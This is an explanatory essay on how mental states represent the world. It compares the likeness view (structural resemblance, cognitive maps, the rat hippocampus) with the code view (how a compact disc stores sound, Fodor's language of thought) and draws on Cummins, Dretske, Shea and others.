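# Likeness or Code: How Mental States and Neural Networks Represent

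## What has to be explained when a state represents something

A mental representation is a state inside a thinker that is about something, usually something outside the thinker. Beliefs, perceptions, memories and hopes all have this property, which philosophers call intentionality, or aboutness. A person can think that there is a red apple in the fruit bowl, and the thought is correct if the apple is there and incorrect if it is not. Yet the thought is presumably a pattern of activity in brain tissue, which is neither red nor apple-shaped. Cummins (1989) similarly points out in *Mental Representation and Meaning* that looking at a red ball does not put a red sphere in the brain, and that the brain does not have to be elastic to represent a rubber ball. A theory of representation has to explain what makes the thought about an apple, rather than about a pear or about nothing.

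Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this the content question and says that it has no agreed answer. Psychologists and neuroscientists have worked successfully without one, but its absence does cause trouble. Researchers can agree on everything an infant responds to and everything it does, and still disagree about whether it represents other people's beliefs or only keeps track of their behaviour. Similar disagreements arise over artificial neural networks, whose internal states researchers also describe as representing things.

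### Vehicle, content and target

A street map illustrates the three parts of a representation. The *vehicle* is the physical thing that does the representing, such as the map's paper and ink, or perhaps a pattern of firing neurons in a brain. The *content* is what the representation conveys about the world, here a layout of streets with the station south of the town hall. The *target* is whatever someone applies the map to on a particular occasion.

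Suppose a driver mistakenly tries to cross one town with a map of the next. The map is accurate for the town it was made for, but the driver is applying it to a town with a different layout. This is a case of *misrepresentation*, in which a content is false of its target.

The distinction between content and target comes from Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, who thought that theories of meaning kept failing to explain error because they lacked it. In one example, a chess program has to represent the board as it would stand after a short series of moves. It instead represents a different position, a stalemate, and so discards the move it was testing. The description is accurate about the position it describes, and counts as an error only because its function at that step was to represent another position. On this account, content and target must be able to vary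 independently. If the content of a state also determined what the state applied to, no state could be wrong.

Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, drew a similar distinction between the topic of a representation and the comment it makes on that topic. A fuel gauge has the tank as its topic and "almost empty" as its comment. The same distinction applies in a mind. When somebody sees a bush beside a path, takes it for a crouching animal and runs, the target is the bush and the content is a crouching animal. Dretske and Cummins determine targets slightly differently. For Dretske, the topic of a photograph is whatever the photographer took a picture of, while for Cummins a target depends on the function of producing that representation at that moment. In everyday cases the two accounts usually identify the same target.

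### Four relations in one thermometer

A vehicle can have several relations to the thing it represents, and they are easy to confuse. A mercury thermometer is simple enough that we can tell them apart.

*Physical likeness* is the sharing of ordinary properties such as colour, shape or size, as when a clay statue has the same shape as a bronze one. The thermometer has a little of this, because its mercury settles at the temperature of the air in the room. But people read the thermometer by looking at the height of the column, not by feeling how warm the mercury is. A height is not a temperature, so they are not relying on the physical likeness.

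The height of a thermometer's mercury column has a *structural resemblance* to temperature, meaning that the relations among the vehicles (the heights) match the relations among the things represented (the temperatures). Mercury expands as it warms, so the warmer the room, the taller the column. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, calls this mirroring and contrasts it with a digital readout. The column is taller at 74 degrees than at 73, but the digits "74" are not more of anything than the digits "73". On Maley's account, maps and photographs also mirror what they represent, but along several dimensions at once.

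A vehicle is *decodable* if some *decoder*, meaning any mechanism or procedure, can recover the content from it. The marks on the glass make decoding easy, but if they were scraped off, anyone with a second thermometer could work out where they belong. The digital readout is just as decodable as the column, though it lacks the column's structural resemblance to temperature. The decoder does not have to be part of the thing decoded. A forester can estimate a tree's age by counting its rings, but, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, nothing in the tree reads them.

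A state can be decodable without actually being *used*, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer in an empty house. Suppose an electrician runs a wire down the tube to the 20-degree mark, so that the rising mercury completes a circuit and switches off a heater. The system now has a *consumer*, a part that reads the vehicle, in a loose sense, and acts on it. Shea says that a consumer does not interpret anything and only reacts to one state as a guide to another that it cannot access directly.

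Not every use of a representation depends on what it represents. Dretske imagined covering a hole in a wall with a picture of a black horse. A picture of a white cow would have hidden the hole equally well, so the picture is useful, but not as a picture. Stirring tea with a thermometer is a similar case. By contrast, when the mercury trips the heater, it does so because of its height, which is the feature that varies with temperature.

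### Borrowed and unborrowed meaning

A thermometer can mean "twenty degrees" to the people who made it or look at it, but without them it is not obvious that the height of its column means anything. Written words are a clearer case: the marks "roses are red" are about flowers because people who know English take them to be. Philosophers call meaning that depends on people in this way derived. They contrast it with original or underived meaning, which a state has without anyone having to interpret it.

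Thoughts cannot all get their meanings from other thoughts. In *Mental Representation and Meaning*, Cummins quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's argument for this. The word "horse" means a certain animal because English speakers mean that animal by it. Explaining the meanings of thoughts in the same way would be circular, because what speakers mean by a word depends on their thoughts.

One could try to break the circle by supposing that parts of the brain use brain states to tell one another things, as speakers use words. Cummins finds this implausible. There is no reason to think that parts of a brain have beliefs and intentions, and if they did, those would also need explaining. Another common reply is that a person's concept of a dog is about dogs because it calls up the look, bark and smell of dogs. Shea observes that this only raises the same question about the mental image, namely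 what makes it an image of a dog.

Theories of mental representation disagree about how a state can have a meaning that doesn't come from someone interpreting it, and it is easy to forget that this is the question. The number of rings in a tree matches its age in years only if the climate was fairly normal; a tree that lived through severe droughts and fires may have fewer. Those rings are inaccurate only by the rule that one ring stands for one year, and a forester chose that rule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the same worry about V4, an area of the visual cortex whose activity many neuroscientists describe as representing colour. If the scientists decide when that activity counts as accurate, they have a theory of what V4 represents to scientists, not the theory they wanted of what it represents for the animal.

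Quine and Davidson made belief depend in some way on language, instead of having language borrow its meaning from thought. Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing those beliefs. Shea regards this as a workable account of belief, but it makes no commitment to inner vehicles, the internal states that carry meaning, so it does not explain what a pattern of neural firing represents.

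### What a theory of content must deliver

A theory has to give each state a reasonably definite content. When someone looks at a dog, the resulting brain state correlates with the presence of a dog, but also with that of a brown furry object and with a certain pattern of light on the retina. A theory on which the state represents everything it correlates with would be useless. Shea requires only that the content be definite enough to explain why the animal succeeds when it is right and fails when it is wrong.

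A theory of representation also has to allow for error, which is difficult. On a toy theory, a state means whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall causes a certain state in an observer, and so does a white wall lit by a hidden red bulb. The state then means "red, or else white under a red light", so an observer who says the white wall is red has made no mistake. The same is true of every would-be error, because whatever causes the state becomes part of its meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". In a passage quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, Dretske argues that only a system capable of misrepresenting has anything approaching meaning when it gets things right.

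People also think about things that are not present to cause their thoughts, such as a mountain in Tibet, the eventual explosion of the sun and Harry Potter. They can think about vegetables in general, even though, as Cummins remarks, every real vegetable is also a carrot or a leek, of some particular size and colour. A present physical link between a thought and its object cannot fully explain what the thought represents, since some thoughts have no existing object and others are about an open-ended class of very different objects.

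Finally, content should help to explain what a creature does. A man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. If he was wrong by fifteen minutes, his error also explains roughly how late he was. In Shea's neural example, cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, fire in a pattern that represents where the rat is. If the pattern is wrong, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. But it is not clear how correctness could explain anything, because whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat actually is, and one neuron excites the next in the same way whether or not the firing is correct.

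If content didn't have to explain anything, a state could very easily have it. Egan describes a device that adds. An observer pairs its physical states with numbers, and the pairing works if putting the device into the state for one number, and then into the state for another, causes it to enter the state for their sum. In a sense, the states then have numbers as their contents. But such mappings are easy to find, and most theorists want a stronger relation between a state and what it represents.

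Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, complains that cognitive scientists have come to use the word "representation" so loosely that it often means little more than an inner state that has effects. This makes a purely mechanical account of the mind, without representations, almost impossible to imagine, which Ramsey takes as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. The usual sense in neuroscience is also undemanding. According to *The physics of representation*, the word generally refers to a systematic relationship between features of the world and the activity of neurons. Such relationships are worth finding, but a state can have them with many things at once, and they do not by themselves determine when the state is in error.

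Not everyone accepts that content should explain behaviour. According to Egan, Noam Chomsky denies that content has any explanatory role in the scientific study of vision or language. On his view, saying that a structure "represents an edge" is only a convenient way of sorting structures by their role in processing. Egan replies that this would count too many states as representations, since any intelligent system is full of intermediate states and surely not all of them are representations. But Egan also thinks that the standard philosophical picture misdescribes the models scientists build. In that picture, a state has its content essentially, and some privileged natural relation determines what that content is.

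### Three views

Three broad views compete to say where unborrowed content comes from, though some theorists combine them.

On the likeness view, mental states represent by *depiction*. A state is about the things it resembles, either physically or, as with a map, in structure.

According to the code view, a state has its content under an *encoding*, a rule that assigns vehicles to contents. The rule need not preserve any likeness between the two. The pits on a compact disc, for example, carry a song without resembling it.

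According to the use view, a state means something only because a consumer relies on it in dealing with the world, so resemblance or decodability alone is not enough.

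## The view that mental states represent by likeness

Likeness is attractive as a source of meaning because it does not depend on convention. A plaster cast has the shape of the face it came from whether or not anyone agrees on what it stands for. If mental states were like the things they are about, perhaps they could represent those things without an interpreter.

The idea is old. Aristotle compared perception to pressing a signet ring into wax. The wax takes on the ring's shape but none of its gold, and a sense takes on the form of a thing without its matter. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) treats this image as an early version of the thought that the mind reflects the structure of the world. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), held that only some ideas resemble qualities in objects. On his view, a person's ideas of an apple's shape and size resemble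 qualities the apple has, but ideas of its colour and taste resemble nothing in it, because its colour and taste are only powers to produce those ideas, and these powers come from how its tiny parts are arranged.

### Engravings and ideas

Descartes attacked the likeness view half a century before Locke, in the *Optics* (1637). He pointed out that an engraving is a little ink on flat paper, but it can show forests, towns and battles. To show a round object from an angle, the engraver must draw an oval, because a circle would look wrong. An image can therefore represent a thing better by resembling it less. Slezak (2001), in *Representation*, quotes Descartes's conclusion that the problem is how images enable the soul to perceive the qualities of objects, not how they resemble those objects.

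The engraving shows that a picture of a circle need not be circular, but the picture still has something in common with the scene. Perspective systematically matches each point on the oval to a point on the circle, and neighbouring points to neighbouring points.

Berkeley objected in 1710 that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". He asked whether we can perceive the external things that our ideas supposedly copy. If we can, he argued, then they are ideas too. If we can't, it makes no sense to claim that a colour is like something invisible, or that hardness is like something nobody could touch. Berkeley was arguing that matter doesn't exist, and few philosophers now accept that conclusion. If mental states are physical states of the brain, they can in principle be like other physical things, but Cummins's example of the red ball showed that they mostly aren't.

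### Matching relations instead of properties

Defenders of likeness responded by giving up physical likeness and keeping structural resemblance. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik, whom Morgan quotes, gave the example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys and levers. Its parts move in relation to one another as the components of a tide do, so it can predict the time of high water even though it looks nothing like a tide.

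The notion has an exact definition. Let *V* be a set of vehicles and *W* a set of things in the world, and let *f* be a rule that assigns to each vehicle *v* a thing *f*(*v*). Let *R* be a relation between vehicles and *S* a relation between things. Then *f* preserves structure, with respect to *R* and *S*, if for any two vehicles *v* and *v′*:

if *R*(*v*, *v′*), then *S*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*v′*)).

In words, whenever *R* holds between two vehicles, *S* holds between the things assigned to them. For a thermometer, *R* is "taller than" and *S* is "warmer than". Mathematicians call such a rule a *homomorphism*. It is an *isomorphism* if every thing has exactly one vehicle and *R* holds between two vehicles exactly when *S* holds between their things. Morgan explains that some theorists prefer homomorphisms because they are less demanding. Several vehicles may correspond to one thing, and some things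 may have no vehicle, just as a usable map leaves out most of the landscape.

Suppose Barton, Ashby and Colby lie in that order along a straight road, and Denton lies due north of Ashby. An animal has one internal state for each town, and each state consists of the firing rates of two neurons, in spikes per second. The rates are (10, 10) for Barton, (20, 10) for Ashby, (38, 10) for Colby and (20, 34) for Denton. The difference between two states is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in the two rates.

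| Towns | Distance in kilometres | Difference between states |
|---|---|---|
| Barton and Ashby | 5 | 10 |
| Ashby and Colby | 9 | 18 |
| Ashby and Denton | 12 | 24 |
| Barton and Denton | 13 | 26 |
| Barton and Colby | 14 | 28 |
| Colby and Denton | 15 | 30 |

Every difference between states is twice the corresponding distance. Under the definition, if *R* is "differs by 2*k* from" and *S* is "is *k* kilometres from", the rule that pairs states with towns preserves structure for every distance *k* in the table. The neurons don't resemble towns and could be anywhere in the brain, and the states are not laid out in space.

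### Judging the shapes of states

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman reported an experiment on this kind of resemblance in *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations*. They asked people to rank the 105 possible pairs of fifteen US states by how similar the two states were in shape. At first the participants saw only the states' names, so they had to compare the shapes from memory. Later they ranked the same pairs while looking at the outlines.

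The two rankings largely agreed. Shepard and Chipman also used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items in a space so that the ones people judge similar lie close together. The arrangement was much the same for remembered and visible shapes, and it reflected recognisable features of the outlines, such as whether the borders were straight or irregular.

Shepard and Chipman looked for a match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations, which they called a *second-order isomorphism*. A first-order isomorphism would hold between an object and its own representation, so the representation of a square would itself be square. Under a second-order isomorphism, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a taste or a flash of light.

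The experiment supports the claim that remembered shapes preserve the similarities among real ones, but it is weaker evidence that memories represent the shapes *by* preserving those similarities. Someone who had memorised a verbal description of each state, such as "nearly a rectangle" or "long, with a panhandle", might have ranked the names in much the same way.

In a later study, *Faithful representation of similarities among three-dimensional shapes in human vision*, Cutzu and Edelman (1996) used unfamiliar shapes that were hard to describe. They generated the shapes by computer, so they knew exactly how much each one differed from the others. Scaling people's similarity judgements recovered this pattern of differences, even when people had learned a label for each shape and compared the shapes from memory. Edelman's slogan, which Slezak quotes, was "representation *of* similarity instead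 of representation *by* similarity". According to *Anxiety about the internal*, neuroscientists now use the same idea to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models, which are otherwise hard to bring together, by comparing the similarities among representations.

### Error as a mismatch of structure

In his 1996 book, Cummins bases a theory of content on structural resemblance, holding that a representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, points out that he means this literally, so a representation represents everything that shares its structure, and does so equally. A street plan would represent any town with the same layout. Which of these towns is the target depends on the plan's function on a given occasion.

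On this theory, error is a mismatch between two structures. Cummins's chess program goes wrong because the representation it builds has the structure of a stalemate, while the position it was supposed to represent does not. The content of that representation does not depend on how the program then uses it.

Mismatch also comes in degrees. If the state for Denton drifts from (20, 34) to (20, 24), it differs from Ashby's state by 14 instead of 24, which corresponds to 7 kilometres instead of 12. The animal's map is then less accurate by a calculable amount, though most of it is still right. Cummins argues in the chapter *More about Error* that accuracy, which has degrees, is usually a better notion than plain correctness for maps, graphs and pictures. He also separates errors that a system could have avoided from *forced errors*, which occur when none of the available representations is correct.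 For example, a zoologist who mistakes a vole for a mouse could have avoided the error, but no Fahrenheit readings can represent one temperature as twice another, because the scale has an arbitrary zero.

Cummins thinks that theories based on use cannot make sense of such errors, because they equate accuracy with effectiveness. Crows greatly outnumber hawks, and a field mouse has to decide quickly which one is overhead. A fast visual system that often mistakes crows for hawks, but never the reverse, may serve the mouse better than a slower, more accurate one. If "accurate" meant "effective", we could not describe the faster system as less accurate but more effective.

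Millikan, whose own theory uses both isomorphism and biological function, thinks that Cummins separates content from use too sharply. A map may have exactly the right structure but be upside down relative to the system using it, which then sets off in the wrong direction. Cummins has to say that the map was applied correctly even if the system breaks down as a result. Millikan replies that a representation has a definite content only under a particular rule for reading it, and that evolution or learning fixes this rule by designing the system to read such representations in a certain way.

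This seems right to me as a criticism of structure on its own, but it leaves the explanation of error largely intact. Even if the consumer settles how to read a map, the map can still be wrong because its structure, read that way, does not fit the town.

### Reasoning with a stand-in

The second argument for likeness concerns thinking about things that are not present. Craik suggested that an organism with a small-scale model of the world in its head could try out several actions on the model and choose the best. If the model has the same structure as the world, what happens in the model is a guide to what would happen in the world.

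The four towns show how this could work. To find out whether Denton is nearer to Barton or to Colby, the animal only has to compare its state for Denton with its states for the other two, which differ from it by 26 and 30. If its states for the towns were four arbitrary labels, it would need a separate record of the distances. It could reason from that record too, so reasoning does not strictly require likeness. But if the states have the right structure, the animal can use them to answer questions whose answers were never stored individually.

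Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) use the rat's hippocampus as a real example in *Structural representations*. Each place cell there fires when the rat is in a certain part of its surroundings, and cells for nearby places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity matches the pattern of distances. While the rat is asleep or apparently planning a route, place cells can also fire in sequences that correspond to paths it could take. If the rat uses these sequences to choose a path, its plans should succeed only to the extent that the sequences match real routes.

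### How content could make a difference

The third argument is that likeness allows a mental state's content, or what it represents, to affect behaviour. In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien (2014) describes a conflict between three plausible claims. The first is that people act as they do because of what their mental states represent. The second is that what those states represent does not depend on the brain's intrinsic properties, which are those it has regardless of its surroundings. The third is that the brain produces behaviour through its intrinsic properties. The second and third claims together seem to imply that content has no effect on behaviour, which contradicts the first.

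O'Brien responds by rejecting the second claim. On the account he developed with Jon Opie, in works including O'Brien and Opie (2004), *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, the physical relations among vehicles mirror the relations among the things represented. Those physical relations help determine both what the vehicles represent and what they cause. By contrast, the shape of the word "apple" can affect a printer or scanner, but has nothing to do with why the word means apples.

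On this account, structure only partly determines what a state represents. The curvatures of a thermostat's metal strip mirror air temperatures, but they also mirror any other set of things with the same order. O'Brien says that the thermostat's dispositions to behave tie the strip to air temperature, and that resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature represents. This is also his answer to Nelson Goodman's complaint that likeness is too common to explain representation.

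Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make a different causal claim, that the resemblance itself causes success. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first alone would change the second in at least some circumstances. For example, if a rat that has learned a maze depends on the resemblance between the maze and the map in its hippocampus, distorting the map should make the rat worse at finding food, and the more the distortion reduces the resemblance, the worse the rat should get.

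A sceptic will object that only the map has changed, so its structure is the cause and its resemblance to the maze plays no causal role. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the map's structure explains why the rat turns left, but whether the rat succeeds depends on how well the map fits the maze. Turning left leads to food in one maze and to a dead end in another, and if someone altered the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would find its food as before.

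This helps with the puzzle of how correctness could explain anything. Correctness need not affect the neurons, because it explains the outcome of the behaviour they produce. Still, on this view, a closer resemblance is not always better, since a very detailed map takes longer to use and may include accidental details that will not recur.

### Morgan's objection

Many philosophers turned to structural resemblance because they were dissatisfied with *detectors*, states that respond to a particular condition and trigger a particular effect. Artiga (2026) describes the dispute between liberal theories, which count detectors as representations, and stricter ones, which reserve the word for more sophisticated mechanisms. Ramsey, who takes the stricter view, argues that the infrared sensor on an automatic tap does the same job as a handle, and that nobody thinks a handle represents hands. He does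 count an S-shaped groove inside a toy car as a representation if it steers the car along a road of the same shape.

Morgan argues that there is no such distinction, because detectors have structural resemblance too. The length of a tree's shadow varies systematically with the height of the sun, and the activity of temperature-sensitive neurons in a fruit fly varies with the heat around it. Even a car's oil light has two states, on and off, that match two conditions of the engine. The light has fewer states than a fuel gauge, but Morgan sees no reason to call only the gauge a measuring instrument.

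Adding conditions about use also fails to distinguish representation by likeness from detection. Morgan considers the psychologist Randy Gallistel's version of the likeness view the strongest. It requires a homomorphism between the internal system and the external one, causal relations that sustain it, and a role for the internal system in guiding behaviour towards the external one. Dretske, the best-known defender of the view that detectors represent, requires that a state respond to a condition and that the organism have come to use the state because it responds in this way. The only apparent difference between the two accounts is the homomorphism, but any reliable response also involves one.

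Morgan's main example is the circadian clock, the chemical cycle of about 24 hours that keeps an organism in step with day and night. Gallistel and Dretske both count it as a representation. Their theories also exclude the same cases. The Somalian cavefish, after millions of years without sunlight, has a 47-hour cycle that tracks nothing outside the fish, so neither theory counts it as a representation. Because plants also have circadian clocks, Morgan concludes that structural representations may be real representations without being distinctively mental.

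Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that detectors have structural resemblance but do not depend on it. If a thermostat were altered so that the shape of the strip at 33 degrees was closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, it would still work as long as each shape switched the furnace correctly. A map does depend on resemblance, so scrambling the relations between the places on it would make it useless.

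The example is less decisive than it looks. In a heater whose output rises smoothly as the strip bends, the order of the shapes matters, and scrambling it would make the room too hot or too cold. One could also scramble a map and rebuild its user to compensate. The cases differ in whether the consumer uses the relations among the states or only reacts to each state separately. This difference is real, but it does not match the everyday division between detectors and maps.

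Their other reply, about control, is that detectors only react to their surroundings, whereas structural representations can operate independently of them, including ahead of events. A person who knows a route by heart can react to each landmark, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. A stranger using satellite navigation also depends on what happens inside the device, which can plan a journey for next week or one that nobody will ever make.

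This marks a clearer boundary and fits the rat's route planning well, but it probably does not exclude plants. A circadian clock keeps its own rhythm and uses daylight mainly to correct it, which comes close to the internally driven process that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe. They can accept this, since they think structural representations range from very simple ones to the models behind human reasoning. But then what is special about minds has to be explained by something other than likeness, such as the ability to plan with a model while disconnected from the world.

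It is also doubtful that every mental representation works by likeness. Simms (2004) argues in *Form and Content in Mental Representation* that states with no resemblance to their objects are better suited to some tasks, including representing abstract properties, combining with other representations and tracking one individual as it changes. For example, a map of the four towns has to place Denton somewhere. An arbitrary symbol may work better when a thinker needs to represent only that Denton exists, or that it is not on the road.

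## The view that mental states represent as a code does, and the compact disc

On the code view, the rule that pairs vehicles with contents can be as arbitrary as the one that pairs the letter S with three short pulses in Morse code. This fits what we know about the brain. Nerve cells serving the eye, ear, skin and nose all signal with trains of brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which are much the same whichever sense they come from.

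The compact disc shows how much a code can hold. It stores an hour of music in a form that nobody could recognise by looking, and a machine can reproduce the music almost perfectly.

### How a disc stores a sound

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns the pressure into a voltage, and a circuit measures the voltage 44,100 times a second for each of the two stereo channels. According to the sampling theorem, these measurements are enough to reconstruct every frequency below half that rate, or 22,050 cycles a second, and people hear little above 20,000. The circuit rounds each measurement, or sample, to one of 65,536 levels, the number that 16 binary digits (bits) can distinguish. One second of stereo therefore takes 1,411,200 bits (44,100 × 2 × 16).

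The recording equipment splits each 16-bit number into two 8-bit bytes. A fixed table then replaces each byte with a pattern of 14 bits, in which at least two and at most ten 0s separate any 1 from the next. On the disc, a 1 is an edge, where a pit begins or ends, and a 0 is a short stretch with no edge. The bytes need replacing because a long run without an edge would make the player lose its timing, and edges too close together would need pits too small for the laser to resolve. Only 267 patterns meet the spacing condition, and the table uses 256, one for each possible byte.

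Consider a pure tone of 441 cycles a second, very close to the A that orchestras tune to. Each cycle takes exactly 100 samples. If the wave peaks at level 10,000, it begins like this:

| Sample | Level of the wave | The two bytes | Pattern for the first byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 01001000100000 |
| 2 | 628 | 2 and 116 | 10010000100000 |
| 3 | 1,253 | 4 and 229 | 01000100000000 |
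| 4 | 1,874 | 7 and 82 | 00100100000000 |

The wave climbs steadily, but the pits do not change steadily with it. The second byte rises twice and then drops, just as the last two digits of a car's mileage drop after 99. The patterns for 0 and 2 have three edges each, and those for 4 and 7 have two.

The recording equipment also separates neighbouring samples. Before using the table, it groups the bytes into sets of 24, adds check bytes calculated from them, and delays each byte by a different amount. This *interleaving* spreads one set over nearly two centimetres of track, and separates even the two halves of a single number by about half a millimetre. It protects the music from scratches. A scratch two millimetres long can wipe out thousands of bits in a row, but once the player has put the bytes back in order, the gaps are small and far apart, and the player can work out the missing bytes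 from the check bytes.

A gramophone groove, by contrast, swings from side to side much as the sound wave does, with wider swings for louder sounds and closer ones for higher notes. This structural resemblance to the sound is visible under a microscope. The groove also wears out gradually. In *The New Analog*, the musician Damon Krukowski describes how the needle digs a little deeper at each playing and leaves surface noise, so that Krukowski's favourite records sound the worst. A compact disc usually plays perfectly until the damage exceeds what the check bytes can repair, and then it clicks or skips.

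### Recordings in philosophy

Philosophers used recordings to think about meaning long before the compact disc, and at first the example supported the likeness view. Wittgenstein (1921), in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, wrote that a gramophone record, a musical thought, a score and the sound waves all stand in the same "pictorial internal relation" that holds between language and the world. On this account, each depicts the others, and they are alike because there are rules for getting from one to another. A musician can read the symphony out of the score, and the symphony can be recovered from the groove by another rule. By that standard a compact disc also depicts its music, because the music can be recovered from it by a rule.

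Guter (2023), in *Carl Stumpf and the Curious Incident of Music in Wittgenstein's Tractatus*, thinks the analogy works only by leaving out the people who perform and transcribe the music. Playing a record is mechanical, but performing a score takes interpretation, and writing down a score from a performance takes a skill that few professional musicians have. Guter also draws on Sterrett (2005), who argues in *Pictures of Sound* that the shared structure includes only what the rules use. If a conductor slows down slightly where the score has no marking, the slowing is in the groove but is not part of the structure the groove shares with the score. A different notation would pick out a different structure. What someone can recover from a vehicle therefore depends partly on how they recover it.

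Hofstadter (1979), in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, uses records to ask where the information is. He gives several reasons for thinking that the music is in the record rather than added by the player. For example, the same player produces different sounds from different records, and each stretch of music matches a stretch of groove. Pressing two buttons on a jukebox also produces music, but the song isn't in the buttons. It takes fewer than 8 bits to choose one of 200 songs, but about 254 million to store three minutes of sound on a compact disc.

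Hofstadter then imagined launching a record of a Bach sonata into space and asked whether an alien civilisation that found it could recover the music. He thought that meaning belongs to an object to the extent that the object acts on intelligence in a predictable way, so if any sufficiently intelligent finder would arrive at the same decoding, the meaning was in the object all along. He was much less sure that aliens would feel anything on hearing it. A compact disc would be a harder test than a record, because the finders would have to work out the table and the interleaving, neither of which is written on the disc, before they saw anything like a wave.

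In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) notes that a compact disc can be in infinitely many physical states, but only some of the differences between them affect a player. A mark on the reverse side changes the disc but not its information, and two good pressings of the same recording are in the same information state. Chalmers borrows Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is "a difference that makes a difference". On this account, information is always relative to something that can respond to it. Chalmers says that his framework has no notion of semantic content. It can specify which of the possible messages a disc holds, but not what the message is about.

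In 2015 Daniel Dennett compared two ways of storing a film. He imagined using a Super-8 projector to show a film to Stone Age hunter-gatherers. They would be amazed, but if they looked closely at the strip they would find small coloured pictures and realise that it wasn't magic. A DVD would puzzle them more, because it has no such pictures. But with some instruction they could learn that a system of differences can store colours and sounds without being coloured or making any noise. Dennett also made a further claim about conscious experience, that the brain never has to turn its signals back into inner colours and sounds.

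### What the disc leaves open

These examples show that an object can store something without physically resembling it, so a brain state needn't be red to carry the colour of a red apple. But the examples don't show that storing something is the same as representing it.

John Haugeland held that a photograph of a written description records the description without having the same content, as Roth explains in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. If the photograph is clear, we can read the description from it, but the photograph shows a pattern of light and dark, not whatever the description is about. A short post called *Music and Photographs* similarly claims that the 0s and 1s on a compact disc carry the music but do not represent it.

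The possibility of error supports this distinction. A disc that contains a wrong note is not wrong about anything on that account. It becomes inaccurate if someone offers it as a recording of last night's concert, where the violinist played the right note, but then that person supplies the target. The disc is a good model of how a brain might store information, but a weaker model of how a brain state could be true or false.

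The analogy also doesn't explain what reads the code in a brain. Engineers chose the table for the compact disc and built players that follow it, and people listen to the result. An inner listener in the brain would need explaining too. If a mechanism simply reacts to the signals instead, it might contribute as much to their meaning as the code does.

A further difficulty is that any lawful code may count as a thin kind of structural resemblance. A homomorphism needs only a relation *R* among vehicles that matches a relation *S* among the things represented. For the disc, let *S* be "is a higher pressure than", and let *R* hold between two sets of pits whenever the first decodes to a higher pressure than the second. The decoding rule then preserves structure perfectly, but it would do so with any table, even a random one, because we used the table to define *R*. In a record's groove, by contrast,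 *R* could be "is further to the left than", which anyone can measure without knowing how records work. It seems reasonable to reserve the term "structural resemblance" for cases where we can identify *R* without consulting the code.

One system can represent both by code and by likeness. After a compact disc player decodes the pits, larger numbers again correspond to higher pressures, and the voltage it sends to the loudspeaker rises and falls with the original sound wave. A brain might similarly store information in one format and process it in another.

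### Thoughts that seem to need symbols

The code view's best argument against likeness is that some thoughts are about things that have no shape to copy. Music is different, because a recording can keep the shape of the sound.

A picture of an empty fruit bowl doesn't specifically express the thought that there is no apple in the bowl, because it equally shows no pear and no lemon. An artist could draw an apple and cross it out, but the cross works because viewers know how to interpret it, not because it looks like an absence. Wittgenstein held that the sign for "not" corresponds to nothing in reality, pointing out that two negations cancel and that a sentence and its denial concern the same reality. If so, the sign has nothing to resemble, and any mark would do as long as the system treats it as reversing whatever it applies to.

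Justice is difficult for a different reason. A fair verdict, an equal division of a cake and the return of a lost wallet are all just, but they don't look alike. A defender of likeness can reply that the concept of justice gets its content from its relations to other concepts, such as being closer to fairness than to cruelty. This is possible in principle, but most of those other concepts are abstract too, so the defender has to explain why the whole arrangement represents justice and not some other set of things with the same pattern.

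The largest prime number is harder still to represent by likeness, because it can't exist. Euclid's proof can start by supposing that it does. Multiplying all the primes up to that one and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. This number must be a new prime or have a new prime as a factor, so there is a prime larger than the supposed largest. Anyone following the proof has to think about the largest prime for several steps before concluding that there isn't one. An illustrator can draw Harry Potter as the books describe him, even though he doesn't exist, but nothing could have the structure of the largest prime, because its description is contradictory. Someone with symbols for "largest" and "prime", and a way to combine them, can still easily form the thought.

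### Fodor's language of thought

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an inner system of symbols with a grammar. The simple symbols need not resemble anything. The meaning of a complex symbol depends on its parts and how they fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn later called this kind of structure combinatorial.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor originally argued that the only plausible psychological models of the time presupposed such symbols. Later arguments started from features of human thought. One is productivity, the ability to think indefinitely many new thoughts, which people would have if they built their thoughts from a finite stock of symbols. Another is systematicity. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we would expect if both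 thoughts contain the same three symbols in a different order.

The theory also explains how arbitrary symbols can produce sensible behaviour. A machine can take any string of the form "P and Q" and write down "P" by finding the "and" and copying whatever comes before it. The machine responds only to the shapes of the symbols, but whenever the first string is true, so is the second. The rules for getting from one string to another match the logical relations among the thoughts, so even on this view there is some structural resemblance between strings and thoughts.

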